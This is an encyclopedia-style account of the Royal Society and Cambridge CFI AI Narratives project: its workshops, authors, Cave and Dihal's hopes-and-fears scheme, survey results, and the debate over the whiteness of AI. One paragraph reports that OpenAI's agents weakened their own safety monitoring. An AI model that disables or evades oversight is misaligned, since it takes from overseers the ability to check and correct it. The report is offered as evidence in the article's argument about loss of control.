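# The AI Narratives project of the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

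## What the project was and who ran it

The AI Narratives project was a study, run from 2017 to 2018, of the stories people tell about intelligent machines. The Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of science, ran it jointly with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. They set out to learn which stories about artificial intelligence (AI) dominate in the English-speaking West, where those stories come from, and how they affect public opinion, policy and research. Most of the work took place in four workshops. The main product was a write-up of them, the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, published at the end of 2018.

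The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is a self-governing fellowship of scientists. It also employs policy staff, several of whom worked on the project. According to the University of Cambridge, Stephen Hawking and other well-known figures launched CFI in October 2016, seven months before the project's first workshop. A £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust pays for CFI, according to Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), and the centre has partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley. Since November 2023, CFI has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside a centre for the study of existential risk and another for "human-inspired" AI.

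### Where the idea came from

In November 2015 the Royal Society began a policy project on machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data instead of following fixed instructions. It hired the polling company Ipsos MORI to find out what the public thought. Ipsos MORI's *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017) describes the work. Interviewers questioned 978 people in their homes across the UK in January and February 2016. The company then held weekend-long discussions in Birmingham and London and evening focus groups in Oxford and Huddersfield, and ran an online community.

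Most participants in the discussions did not know the term "machine learning", though most had come across some use of it. They generally cared little about how the technology worked. They wanted to know who was behind an application and why, who would gain from it, whether the job needed a machine at all, and whether people would lose human contact they valued. In the survey, respondents split evenly over whether the benefits outweighed the risks. Participants raised four kinds of risk: the technology might harm, replace, depersonalise or restrict them. Replacement and depersonalisation resemble the fears of obsolescence and alienation that two members of the AI Narratives team, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, later traced through fiction.

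The AI Narratives team wrote that their project grew out of questions from this dialogue and from the Royal Society's separate work on data governance with the British Academy, its counterpart for the humanities and social sciences. They did not list the questions, but the link is fairly easy to reconstruct. If people know little about a technology and still hold views on it, those views must come from somewhere. The team wrote in the 2018 report that people draw on their own experience of existing products and on prevalent stories about the future. The dialogue provides good evidence that public knowledge was thin. The team cited a House of Lords committee report for the influence of stories.

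According to the project page of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, AI and robotics arrive "pre-loaded with meaning" because people imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build them, and the media attention is out of proportion to what the machines can do. The Royal Society's staff relied more on precedent. In December 2017, halfway through the project, Susannah Odell, a policy adviser there, wrote a post for the Society about a промise made in 1954 by Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, that nuclear power would make electricity "too cheap to meter". It did not, and critics of nuclear power still bring the phrase up. Odell worried that early optimism about AI could accidentally set similar milestones.

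### The four workshops

More than 150 people took part in the workshops, by the Royal Society's count. They came from AI research, literary and film studies, anthropology, gender studies, the history of science, journalism, government, politics and business. The annex to the 2018 report lists fifty speakers.

The first workshop, held on 16 May 2017 at Hughes Hall, a Cambridge college, covered the most common stories about intelligent machines and their historical roots. Eleven of the twelve speakers worked at universities; the other was Claire Craig of the Royal Society. The speakers included Elly Truitt, who had written a book on medieval robots, and Gabriel Recchia, who has used computational methods to study film subtitles. In its summary, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence noted a recurring concern with control, that people might fail to master AI as a tool or that AI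 might acquire aims of its own. Speakers also discussed whose interests the most common stories reflect, and how picturing AI as human makes it harder to understand systems that are narrow or spread across many machines.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, a second group discussed lessons for AI from the way people had talked about earlier technologies. The eight speakers, all academics, included scientists who had been closely involved in those debates, three of them fellows of the Royal Society. Their talks became three short case studies. The one on nuclear power is about hype and fear, though some participants thought the fear had done good by making engineers build safety into their habits. The one on genetically modified crops describes how they became a "lightning rod" for wider anger about corporate power and globalisation. The one on climate change is about uncertainty, and how differently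 scientists and the public understand a phrase such as "low confidence". The team acknowledged that these accounts reflect the experience of individuals, so they are better read as informed testimony than as histories of the debates.

The third workshop, "AI myth and reality", was part of CFI's annual conference at Jesus College, Cambridge, on 13 and 14 July 2017. Participants discussed how stories were shaping the development of AI and what part the arts and the media played. Many AI and robotics researchers took part, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and Google DeepMind, and Neil Lawrence of the University of Sheffield and Amazon. The programme also included philosophers, a Science Museum curator and Cassian Harrison of the television channel BBC4.

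The last workshop followed almost ten months later, on 3 May 2018. The organisers presented their findings to people who talk about AI for a living and asked what researchers and communicators should do differently. The twenty speakers included Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, Sally Davies of the online magazine *Aeon*, two people from the BBC, a civil servant from the department then responsible for digital policy, and the graphic artist Sydney Padua.

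The speakers came from many disciplines, but only three of the fifty had a post at a university outside Britain, all in the United States. Five of the report's seven authors were also speakers, so they were partly writing up their own talks.

### The authors and the money

Four of the seven authors came from the Cambridge side. Stephen Cave, then CFI's executive director, has a doctorate in philosophy and spent nearly a decade in the British Foreign Office as a policy adviser and diplomat. Cave is now CFI's academic director and co-director of the Institute for Technology and Humanity, which houses CFI, according to the institute's profile. Kanta Dihal coordinated the project as a postdoctoral researcher. Dihal's doctorate, from an English faculty, was on how writers explain rival interpretations of quantum physics to adults and children. Dihal is now an associate professor in science communication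 at Imperial College London, according to its staff page.

Sarah Dillon, a scholar of literature and film, directed CFI's programme on narratives and justice and is now professor of literature and the public humanities at the University of Cambridge, according to its staff page. Beth Singler trained in theology and religious studies and held a research fellowship in AI at Homerton College, Cambridge. The University of Zurich's staff page now lists Singler as assistant professor in digital religion.

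The other three worked for the Royal Society. Claire Craig, its chief science policy officer, trained as a geophysicist and had earlier directed the UK Government Office for Science. Craig headed The Queen's College, Oxford, from 2019 to 2025 and holds a fellowship at Durham University for the last three months of 2026, according to the Durham profile. Jessica Montgomery, a senior policy adviser and former House of Commons clerk, now directs ai@cam, Cambridge's university-wide AI programme. Lindsay Taylor was a policy adviser at the Society until October 2018.

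No one on the team was primarily an AI researcher. The technical knowledge came from the workshops and from one of the reviewers.

The Leverhulme Trust funded Cave, Dihal and Dillon through its grant to CFI. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Singler during the project through a grant to the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge. The funding note in the 2018 report lists no companies, but a footnote discloses that DeepMind, the AI company, supported two of the public-engagement schemes the team describes approvingly, including the Royal Society's own lecture series.

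### What counts as an AI narrative

The team used the literary theorist Mieke Bal's definition of a narrative as an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts that 'tell a story'". A narrative in this sense can be true or invented, and need not involve words. For "intelligence", the team used the philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's description, "the sorts of things that minds can do". An AI narrative is then any portrayal, in fiction or non-fiction, of a machine that someone has called intelligent. Such machines include robots, androids, automata and human-machine hybrids such as cyborgs.

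The team counts a wide range of stories as AI narratives. It treats the golden attendants in the *Iliad*, to whom Homer gives minds and voices of their own and who serve the smith-god Hephaestus, as the oldest known story of something like AI. AI narratives also include a *Terminator* film, a newspaper story about new software printed under a picture of the Terminator, and a television advertisement in which a mother sets up Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to coach the father before she leaves him alone with their child. The team includes *Frankenstein* too, while granting that its creature is biological.

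The project covered many kinds of narrative because the team wanted to study the whole "narrative ecosystem". Someone who reads about medical software in the morning and watches a robot film at night does not think about the two separately. But an epic poem, a news report and an advertisement reach different people and are meant to be believed to different degrees, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the others. The introduction to the 2018 report also equates narratives about AI with the ways in which the technology is "portrayed and perceived", which makes it hard to test whether narratives change perceptions, because perceptions are already counted as part of the narrative.

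### What kind of document the report is

The authors call their report a "write-up". They synthesised what people had said at the workshops, for readers in the media, government, universities and industry. They cite some published work but state that they did not attempt a systematic review, which would have meant searching the literature by fixed rules and weighing everything they found. Where they describe "prevalent" stories without a citation, they are giving the considered view of well-informed workshop participants. They confined the report to the English-speaking West and gave most attention to the UK. Much of their advice takes the form of questions for people who write or speak about AI, such as what images might replace the humanoid robot.

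In the introduction, the team lists three worries as its motives for the project: that common stories had diverged from the state of the science, that stories of fear were too prevalent, and that both the storytellers and the people and machines they portrayed lacked diversity. All three reappear later as conclusions, in much the same form. They may well be right, but nobody designed the workshops to test them.

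Four people peer reviewed the text: Zoubin Ghahramani, a machine learning specialist who was then chief scientist at Uber; Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist at Oxford; Mary Morgan, a historian and philosopher of economics at the London School of Economics; and Amanda Rees, of the sociology department at York. The review was not entirely independent, since Rees had spoken at the fourth workshop and the authors cite Morgan's work on narrative in science.

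The institutions' own pages give conflicting dates. The report's back cover is dated November 2018, but the Royal Society released it on 11 December. The Society's release notice, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), places all four workshops "earlier this year", though three of them met in 2017. The University of Cambridge's feature for the same day, *From Homer to HAL*, misprints the year of publication as 2019. It also calls the project the first large-scale one of its kind, though this is the university's description of its own work, and mentions that CFI sent written evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI in December 2017, before the workshops were over.

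The Royal Society has since archived its project page, *AI narratives*. A general notice at the top warns that the content may not match the Society's current position or the latest thinking, but it does not withdraw any particular claim.

Members of the team carried the work on, together and separately:

- 2018–2022: Global AI Narratives (research project)
- 2019: "Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality"
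- 2019: "'Scary Robots': Examining Public Responses to AI"
- 2020: *AI Narratives: A History of Imaginative Thinking about Intelligent Machines*
- 2020: "The Whiteness of AI"
- 2021: *Storylistening: Narrative Evidence and Public Reasoning*
- 2023: "What AI Researchers Read"
- 2023: "Who makes AI?"
- 2023: *Imagining AI: How the World Sees Intelligent Machines*

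## What the common stories about AI share

The AI Narratives team said that storytellers in the English-speaking West tend to give AI a human body, which the team called embodiment, and to picture its effects as either wonderful or terrible. The team based both claims mainly on the first and third workshops and had very little quantitative evidence for them.

### The human body

In their 2018 report, the Royal Society and CFI team offered three explanations for why AI is portrayed in human form. First, people in the West widely believe that humans are the most intelligent animals, so they start from a human when they imagine any other intelligent being, as they have with gods, angels and demons. Second, storytellers give machines human jobs. Hephaestus's golden attendants work as servants, and C-3PO in *Star Wars* is a translator and diplomat, so it is natural to portray both as metal versions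 of the people they imitate. Third, film and television need bodies on the screen, and the simplest way to put a machine into a human drama is to have an actor play it. Viewers of *Westworld* sympathise easily with its robots because they are watching human actors express emotion.

These explanations lead to different predictions, though the team did not draw them out. If people cannot easily imagine intelligence apart from humans, human-shaped machines should be about as common in novels as in films. If the demands of the screen are the cause, novelists should feel freer to imagine other forms. The team's own counter-examples favour the second explanation, because they come from prose fiction. In E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops", humanity depends on and worships a machine that extends through its whole world, until the machine fails. The AI in Robert Heinlein's novel *The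 Moon is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) runs on a mainframe computer and can take on male or female personalities. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, benevolent AIs called Minds govern a society without being tied to any one body.

Some films also feature AIs without human bodies. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) includes among the famous machine rebels HAL 9000, the murderous spaceship computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence network that becomes self-aware in the *Terminator* films. The humanoid Terminator, whose picture British newspapers often print beside stories about AI, is only one of Skynet's soldiers. Human embodiment is therefore more typical of the images people remember than of the plots. This fits a study of science-fiction AI, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, in which at least two of the four types of fictional AI have little human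 appearance.

Roboticists have often copied animals rather than humans. William Grey Walter built a pair of robot tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, in 1948, and engineers have since modelled sensors on whiskers. The team found few stories that model AI on animals. One is Ted Chiang's novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* (2010), about a relationship with an AI whose avatar is an animal. Humanoid machines, by contrast, usually have a sex and a skin colour.

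### Wonderful or terrible

The team suggested that hopes for AI run so high because people see it as a master technology, one that amplifies the mental powers behind everything else humans have achieved. As an example, it cited a 2014 article by the scientists Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, who put the end of war, disease and poverty high on the list of what AI might bring and wrote that creating it would be the biggest event in human history. The team did not quote the next sentence, which warned that it might also be the last such event unless people learn how to avoid the risks. The full passage is a better example of the team's point than the quoted part, since it shows the same people holding both the extreme hope and the extreme fear.

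The team attributed the gloom to the need for conflict in stories. A perfect world makes a dull story, so writers find dystopias much easier to make engaging. This is surely right, but it would apply to stories about almost anything, so it cannot explain why intelligent machines in particular go wrong in the way they do.

Cave and Dihal argued that people want machines that can do everything a person can do and more, as servants, soldiers, oracles and lovers. Such machines would need minds of their own, and better ones than ours, but people also want them to obey. Cave and Dihal described this as a wish for beings "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status". Dihal also argued in a lecture at Cambridge that the qualities a machine would need to fulfil our hopes are the ones that would let it choose not to.

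AI was still being portrayed in extremes after the project ended. Rehak (2026), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, examined public discussion of AI since the release of ChatGPT and listed a two-sided, all-or-nothing portrayal as one of the pervasive narratives.

### Four hopes and four fears

Cave and Dihal developed this idea into a scheme in their 2019 paper on hopes and fears for intelligent machines. According to Baker's *Uncertainties and ambivalence surrounding AI* (2024), they examined more than 300 works from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, including the 35 best-grossing robot films, older fiction that was still in print or considered classic, and non-fiction such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. They then checked whether their categories also fitted much earlier stories about automata. The resulting scheme has four hopes, each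 paired with a fear.

Immortality is the hope that AI will keep people alive and healthy, through personalised medicine or new drugs or, more ambitiously, by uploading their minds to computers. The corresponding fear is inhumanity, where a person pursuing a longer life becomes more machine than human and loses their identity. In the film *Transcendence* (2014), a dying scientist's wife uploads his mind, and the resulting system grows until others must destroy it to save humanity.

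Ease is the hope of freedom from drudgery. It turns into obsolescence when people who wanted less work are no longer needed for any work at all.

Gratification concerns what people would do with the free time. AI would entertain them, keep them company and satisfy their desires. The fear is alienation, in which people come to prefer machines to one another. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's 1816 story "The Sandman", for example, the hero falls in love with a beautiful automaton and goes mad when he discovers that she is a machine.

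Dominance is the hope for power over others, which Cave and Dihal see as a way to protect the good life imagined in the other hopes. Its oldest image is probably Talos, the bronze giant of Greek legend who threw boulders at ships approaching Crete. The corresponding fear is uprising, in which the weapons turn on their owners. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", ends with the robots destroying their makers.

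Each hope for AI depends on people controlling the machine, and if they lose control, the matching fear comes true. Cave and Dihal concluded that the hopes are unstable, because whatever would fulfil a hope also makes the matching dystopia possible.

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) shows these steps for gratification and alienation. Theodore, a lonely man who writes other people's personal letters for a living, buys an operating system called Samantha. Samantha organises his email, listens to him at any hour and understands him better than anyone else does, and he falls in love. Samantha has to learn quickly, be curious and want things to be such good company, but those same abilities soon lead Samantha to outgrow him and eventually leave. The Santa Clara University essay *The heart as automaton* dwells on the point where Samantha becomes incomprehensible to Theodore and reveals a vast network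 of other users.

The film also shows a weakness in the scheme, which is that "control" covers all the cases because its meaning changes from one to the next. Alienation, as Cave and Dihal define it, sets in well before Theodore loses control of anything. He withdraws from other people while Samantha is doing exactly what he paid for, and his former wife tells him that he cannot handle real emotions. When Samantha leaves, he goes back to human company. Similarly, in the case of ease and obsolescence, a machine that takes someone's job has usually not escaped anybody's control, though the worker never controlled it. The machine breaks free only in an uprising.

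*Her* also fits poorly with the 2018 report, because it is a successful film about an AI with no body. *Her AI Woman*, a review in PopMatters, praised the film for being neither predictably utopian nor predictably dystopian.

The categories are also broad. Baker applied them to well-known films and found all four fears in both *The Matrix* and *Minority Report*, and all four hopes, to some extent, in *Blade Runner 2049*. This breadth makes the scheme useful for describing a film, but if most films fit most categories, a good fit is not much evidence that Cave and Dihal have found the right ones.

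At the first workshop, Gabriel Recchia presented an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles, in which control, or the loss of it, was a recurring motif in films about AI. Recchia's 2020 chapter *The Fall and Rise of AI* covers films from the silent era to the present. The subtitle analysis is the nearest thing to a count behind the 2018 report's claims about content, and it is useful because Recchia did not start from Cave and Dihal's categories. But the team gave no figures for the finding and did not compare films about AI with other films. Characters in war films and thrillers presumably often talk about control too. Subtitles also record speech, so they cannot show whether the machine on screen has a body.

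The team wrote that Recchia's result "directly reflected" what members of the public had said in the Royal Society's dialogue on machine learning. That conclusion seems hasty, because people in the dialogue mostly wanted to know who was behind an application and who would gain from it. Those are worries about companies and governments, while films about AI are more often about a machine that nobody controls. Peiro (2025) combined computational text analysis with close interpretation and found AI films polarised in other ways, by place, period and gender.

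### What the British public made of these stories

Cave and Dihal next tried their scheme on the public, working with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. *Scary Robots* (2019) reports their online survey of 1,078 people from a panel that the market research company GfK ran for the BBC. The researchers weighted the answers to match the UK population. They carried out the survey years before most people had talked to a chatbot, so it is now a historical record.

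Most respondents (85%) had heard of AI. The researchers asked them to describe it to a friend, and 622 did. In 42% of the answers, people described computers doing things like learning, thinking or deciding. The researchers counted these as plausible definitions, and there were more of them than they had expected. People mentioned robots in 25% of the answers (156). This is decent evidence that people picture AI with a body, as films do, although only 14 respondents mentioned fiction. Some gave a feeling instead of a description, and 36 wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy".

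The researchers then asked no further questions of people who had not heard of AI. They gave the others a definition of it and showed them eight statements in random order, one for each hope and fear, without labelling any as good or bad. For each statement, respondents said whether they had come across the idea, how they felt about it on a scale from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited), and how likely it was to come true. In the figures from Cave and colleagues below, "concerned" means a score of 1 to 3 and "excited" a score of 8 to 10, with the same cut-offs for "unlikely" and "likely".

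| Narrative | Had heard of it | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | 19% | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 8% | 38% | 12% | 30% |
| Ease | 53% | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Obsolescence | 55% | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Gratification | 16% | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |
| Alienation | 20% | 8% | 51% | 18% | 25% |
| Dominance | 30% | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
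| Uprising | 44% | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |

Only ease and immortality excited more people than they worried. Concern about dominance is understandable because the statement was about smarter weapons, and many people dislike weapons whoever owns them. The result for gratification surprised the researchers. They had written that statement as a plain hope, in which AI becomes "the perfect friend", always there to listen and ready to meet every desire, but 30% were concerned and 11% excited. Cave and colleagues took this to mean that, despite the cheerful wording, people recognised a scenario in which machines replace human company.

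That may well be what happened, and it is roughly what a viewer of *Her* would predict. But some people may have reacted to the phrase "our every desire", which makes the friend sound slightly sinister. The two percentages also make the reaction look stronger than it was. Most people gave a score in between or none at all, and the researchers report an average of 6, just on the excited side of the middle.

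The wording of other statements also caused problems. Cave and colleagues admit that two of them overlapped through an oversight. They meant the obsolescence statement to be about jobs, but it described machines replacing humans "in jobs, relationships and socialising", which also covers much of alienation. The two tied for the highest level of concern, at 51%, and may partly measure the same worry. The statements also differed in how extreme they were. To agree with the ease statement, a respondent only had to think that computers would do more tasks for people, whereas the immortality statement was about living forever. The researchers noted that four of the statements described extreme thresholds and scored lower than those about gradual change.

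To support their claim that the pairs are real, the researchers pointed out that people had heard of each hope about as often as its matching fear (53% for ease and 55% for obsolescence, for example). But immortality, inhumanity, gratification and alienation all fall between 13% and 20%, so any two of them would make an equally convincing pair. Dominance and uprising, which are supposed to be a pair, are 14 points apart. The survey is better evidence that people have mixed feelings about AI than that their feelings come in these four pairs.

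The researchers also overstated one result. They wrote that most respondents thought ease, dominance, obsolescence and uprising were likely to come true, but fewer than half thought so for any of the four. More people called each one likely than unlikely. Still, a lot of people (30%) expected an uprising, in which computers become "more powerful than us", while 16% thought it unlikely.

Women were less likely than men to have heard of the immortality, dominance or uprising narratives. The researchers thought this might be because science fiction has a long history of being written for boys. People with lower incomes and less education were less likely to have heard of the uprising narrative (39%, against 47% of the better-off group). This puzzled Cave and colleagues, because tabloids so often illustrate stories about AI with a Terminator.

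Sixty-two percent of respondents said they could not influence how AI develops. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" Others blamed big business or weak governments, or thought the technology would arrive whatever anyone did. Here again, people felt they lacked control over other people at least as much as over machines.

Later figures tend to measure different things. According to a UK government analysis of AI skills, which draws on a workshop held in May 2024, 21% of the public are confident that they can use AI in daily life. This figure does not show whether people have become more hopeful about AI or more afraid of it.

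### How far the stories are from the technology

The team's main complaint about all these stories was what it called a disconnect. It wrote that most of them deal with a very small part of AI research or with things "decades if not centuries away", and warned that this could lead to "false fears". This combines two separate complaints. The first is that people picture a humanoid robot, although AI is mostly software. The second is that people worry about machines escaping human control, which the team thought too remote to worry about yet.

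The complaint that stories give AI a human form has held up well. In the Royal Society's *The stories we all tell about technology* (2017), Susannah Odell contrasted human-like AI with real AI, which was spread across complex systems and helped doctors to detect breast cancer or emergency services to respond to floods. The most capable AI of late 2026 is still software, and somebody who pictures a Terminator will have a poor idea of it. But Odell's examples are now dated. They are narrow tools for particular jobs, while the systems that now attract most attention are general-purpose language models that people talk to. In that respect, these models are more like Samantha than like the flood-warning system.

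The complaint about substance has fared much worse. In 2018 the team wrote that human-like AI might take "decades or centuries, if it is ever possible at all". It cited nobody for this and did not define "human-like". Even the short end of that range means the late 2030s. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that this length had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely software work, so METR has not shown that a model can do everything a person can. But "centuries" now looks badly wrong, and it is now hard to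 doubt that human-like AI is possible.

Loss of control is no longer only a plot device. ABC News reported in October 2026, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, that agents built by OpenAI had weakened the company's safety monitoring. The machines got around the means by which people meant to keep them in check, a part of the old story that the team had placed in the distant future. The incident was nothing like Skynet's war on humanity, and there is no need to imagine that the agents resented their makers.

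Within months, two of the team's own members, Cave and Dihal, were more careful. They wrote with Coughlan that whether any of the eight narratives counts as extreme "depends on one's standpoint", because experts disagree so widely about what AI could do. Others have gone further than the team did. In *Orga is not Mecha*, Heffernan (2023) traces the idea of AI as a threat to human existence to fiction, and argues that people do damage when they read such fiction literally. Heffernan may be right about where many people first met the idea, but that does not settle whether the fear is justified. Evidence about how AI systems behave now is far more relevant to that question than the history of film.

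A subtler defence of the team's position draws on Dihal's chapter in the 2020 book *AI Narratives*. Dihal argues that uprising stories rework much older accounts of intelligent people whom others used as tools, and are not about the technology. On this reading, Čapek's robots revolt because they are slaves, and it would be silly to judge *R.U.R.* as a forecast of software. This is persuasive about the plays and films, but it does not justify the phrase "false fears", because the team called the fears false on the grounds that the technology was so far away.

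## Who is missing from the stories

If stories about robot uprisings are versions of old stories about slaves, as Dihal argued, it matters who has been telling them. The AI Narratives team used the term "narrative injustice" for three problems: members of some groups are less likely to have written the common stories about AI, they are less likely to be the main characters, and the stories may repeat stereotypes or other biases. In the 2018 report, the team mainly had women and people of colour in mind.

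These problems can occur separately. A man can write a film with a female scientist as its hero, for example, and a film can be full of stereotypes even if a woman wrote it. The team gave no figures for authors or main characters, so its evidence was mostly about stereotypes.

Its main example was Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014). Nathan, who runs a search-engine company, builds a female robot called Ava and brings in an employee, Caleb, to judge whether she has a mind like a human's. The team objected that the verdict on Ava's intelligence rests with a man who is not an expert and whom Nathan chose because he would find her attractive. The team described the plot fairly, but it is less clear that the film reinforces the stereotype, because Nathan is the villain and both men suffer badly for misjudging Ava. A viewer could easily take the film as an attack on the two men, a reading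 the team did not discuss.

The team also mentioned a few films that depart from the usual portrayals. In Lynn Hershman Leeson's *Conceiving Ada* (1997), the AI researcher is a woman, and the AI takes the form of a dog and a bird. The short film *Robots of Brixton* (2011) criticises the habit of portraying robots as White. The team's point was that few people have seen either film.

### Why the range stays narrow

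The team gave social, economic and literary reasons. The social reason is that people from disadvantaged groups have less access to training, money and influential platforms. Few well-known storytellers seem to address them either, so people in these groups may take less interest in AI and be less likely to work in it, even though it affects their lives.

The economic reason is that films cost a lot, so studios prefer to back ones that resemble past successes. The team quoted Lana Wachowski, co-director of *The Matrix*, who complained that "the system abhors originality". Newspapers short of money and time similarly reuse familiar pictures, such as those of the Terminator. But studios will also copy an unconventional film if it succeeds, which offers some hope. The team thought Netflix had made it easier for cheap films to find a large audience.

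The literary reason is that fiction needs conflict, which the team also blamed for the stories' gloom. This need does not explain who is missing, because a Black woman can have as much conflict with a robot as anyone else. The social and economic reasons must therefore explain most of the absence.

### "The Whiteness of AI"

The 2018 report briefly discusses stock images of robots, which tend to show a white plastic man with Caucasian features. Cave and Dihal developed this into a full argument in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020). They use "White" for ethnicity and "white" for colour, and argue that the English-speaking West mostly portrays AI as one or both.

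"The Whiteness of AI" first presents evidence that people see race in machines. It cites experiments in which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues tinted pictures of a humanoid robot called Nao to match the skin of Black and White people. Between 53% and 70% of participants gave the robot the race that its colour suggested, and between 7% and 20% chose "does not apply". Other researchers used a video game in which players should shoot only armed targets. Players' bias against robots coloured as Black was similar to their bias against Black people.

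Cave and Dihal then gave four kinds of evidence that AI is usually White:

- **Humanoid robots.** Sophia, a robot with a White woman's face, has given television interviews and received Saudi citizenship. Cave and Dihal also quoted two robotics researchers who found that nearly all lifelike robots have "Asian or Caucasian" features, though this supports only half of their claim.
- **Chatbots and voice assistants.** These have no skin, but they do have a dialect, usually standard middle-class English. A former Apple employee recalled asking why the team working on Siri's speech recognition was not covering African American English. The boss replied that Apple's products were for the premium market.
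- **Stock images.** Cave and Dihal searched Google for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence robot" in April 2020, using an anonymous browser so that their own search histories would not affect the results. Many of the first set were abstract pictures of brains and circuits. Almost all of the second set showed white or White robots.
- **Film and television.** White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop and the androids of *Blade Runner*, and voice HAL and Samantha. *Westworld* and *Humans* were recent exceptions.

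Cave and Dihal offered three interpretations. The simplest is that White people make most of these products and pictures, and treat White as the default. They thought this was true but not a full explanation, because the same industries have often portrayed aliens as non-White. Ming the Merciless, the emperor in *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian stereotype, and critics have called Jar Jar Binks in *Star Wars* a West Indian one.

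Their second interpretation is that people picture AI as White because they expect it to be intelligent, do professional work and hold power, all of which Western culture has long associated with White people. The third is that White robot servants would let White people live in ease without needing people of colour even as servants.

The comparison with aliens is the best part of the argument, because it shows that White film-makers do not make everything White. But White actors have also played most of the leading human roles in Hollywood films, and robots are often leading characters. It would help to know whether AI characters are White more often than human characters in the same films, but Cave and Dihal did not count them. The third interpretation has the least support, because they drew it from critical writing about race, utopias and advertisements and had no evidence of what designers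 or audiences want.

Cave and Dihal predicted three harms from pictures of White AI. The pictures could strengthen the association between White people and intelligence, and so influence who applies for and gets jobs in AI. They could place machines above people of colour in an existing hierarchy, which would matter when a machine makes decisions about those people. They could also draw attention to the risks for White professionals and away from people whom AI is likely to affect more. Cave and Dihal did not test these predictions, and they said that their interpretations and the implications needed further investigation.

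### Replies to Cave and Dihal

In *More than Skin Deep* (2021), the philosopher Shelley Park accepted much of this but thought it left out gender. Park pointed out that 14 of the 18 robots in the second image search look like men, and several are posed like Rodin's *Thinker*. But Siri and Alexa had soft, patient female voices, and the maker of Sophia modelled its face partly on Audrey Hepburn and partly on his wife. Companies sell AI as a helpful White woman even though people imagine it as a White man thinking alone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that male engineers simply make machines in their own image.

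Park also argued that more diverse casting would not solve the problem. A Black actor, James Earl Jones, voices Darth Vader, but the character still represents the dark side. Bender, the robot in *Futurama*, comes from a factory in Tijuana, and he drinks, smokes and gambles. Cave and Dihal had noted that a White actor voices him, but Park replied that a Mexican actor would be playing the same stereotype.

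In *Race and AI* (2021), Cave and Dihal agreed with Park but added that only White machines get a wide range of roles, such as genius, child or killer, while others get a few stereotyped parts. They returned to *Ex Machina*, which has three female androids. Ava, who is White, is eloquent and outwits everyone. Kyoko, who is East Asian, is a silent servant whom Nathan abuses. Jasmine, an earlier Black model, appears without a head. This criticism of the film is stronger than the one in the 2018 report because it compares characters within the same story.

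Cave and Dihal also described a dilemma raised by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. A White robot repeats the association between White people and intelligence, but most robots are built to serve, and one that looks Black repeats the much uglier association between Black people and servitude. Sparrow's answer is to avoid human features. Cave and Dihal saw a drawback in this, because people often trust human-like machines more. In one study, people felt closer to a chatbot whose avatar shared their race, especially if they were Black. Their other two suggestions apply mainly to fiction. Writers can criticise the stereotype openly, as *Westworld* does when the android Maeve rebels against the role her owners gave her, or they can cast people of colour as powerful machines. In *Outside the Wire* (2021), Anthony Mackie plays a clever and morally complicated android soldier.

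Park disagreed with Cave and Dihal about the Terminator. Park saw Arnold Schwarzenegger's huge muscles and the dark scenes around him as signs of a "savage" who threatens White humanity. Cave and Dihal saw the same muscles as a sign of White self-discipline, the mind's victory over the body. The disagreement shows how much their method depends on interpretation, and it is hard to say what evidence could settle it.

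The online magazine Quillette published a far more hostile reply, *The White of the AI*, which contends that the essence of AI is "the automation of mathematics and logic" and has nothing to do with race. This misses the point, because Cave and Dihal were writing about how people picture AI, and a picture can be racially loaded whatever the mathematics is like. The essay also mentions the many people in India and China who work in AI. That is relevant to the predicted harm to the workforce, but much less so to British and American films.

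Other objections in the same essay are better. The writer counted only 39 images in the paper and found that the 18 robot pictures show fewer than ten different robots. The writer also argues that plastic is often white anyway, and that nobody assigns a race to a white fridge. Bartneck's experiments do not fully answer this last objection, because the researchers tinted their robot to match human skin. The experiments show that people can see race in a robot, but not that people see a White person in plain white plastic. Bartneck and colleagues wrote only that such robots are "presumably White".

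However, the colour of plastic cannot explain the faces and voices, or the casting of actors. Quillette is also wrong to treat the 39 images as all the evidence, since Cave and Dihal discussed many more films and products in the text. Cave and Dihal's claim is fairly convincing for films and realistic robots, but weaker for plastic robots.

### Counting the scientists

For their next study, *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave and Dihal worked with Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney to count AI scientists and engineers in films by gender. From 1,413 films that had earned a lot of money or won prizes, they identified 142 from 1920 to 2020 that featured AI. Of these, 86 included at least one AI scientist or engineer. Nine of the 116 scientists and engineers in these films (8%) were female.

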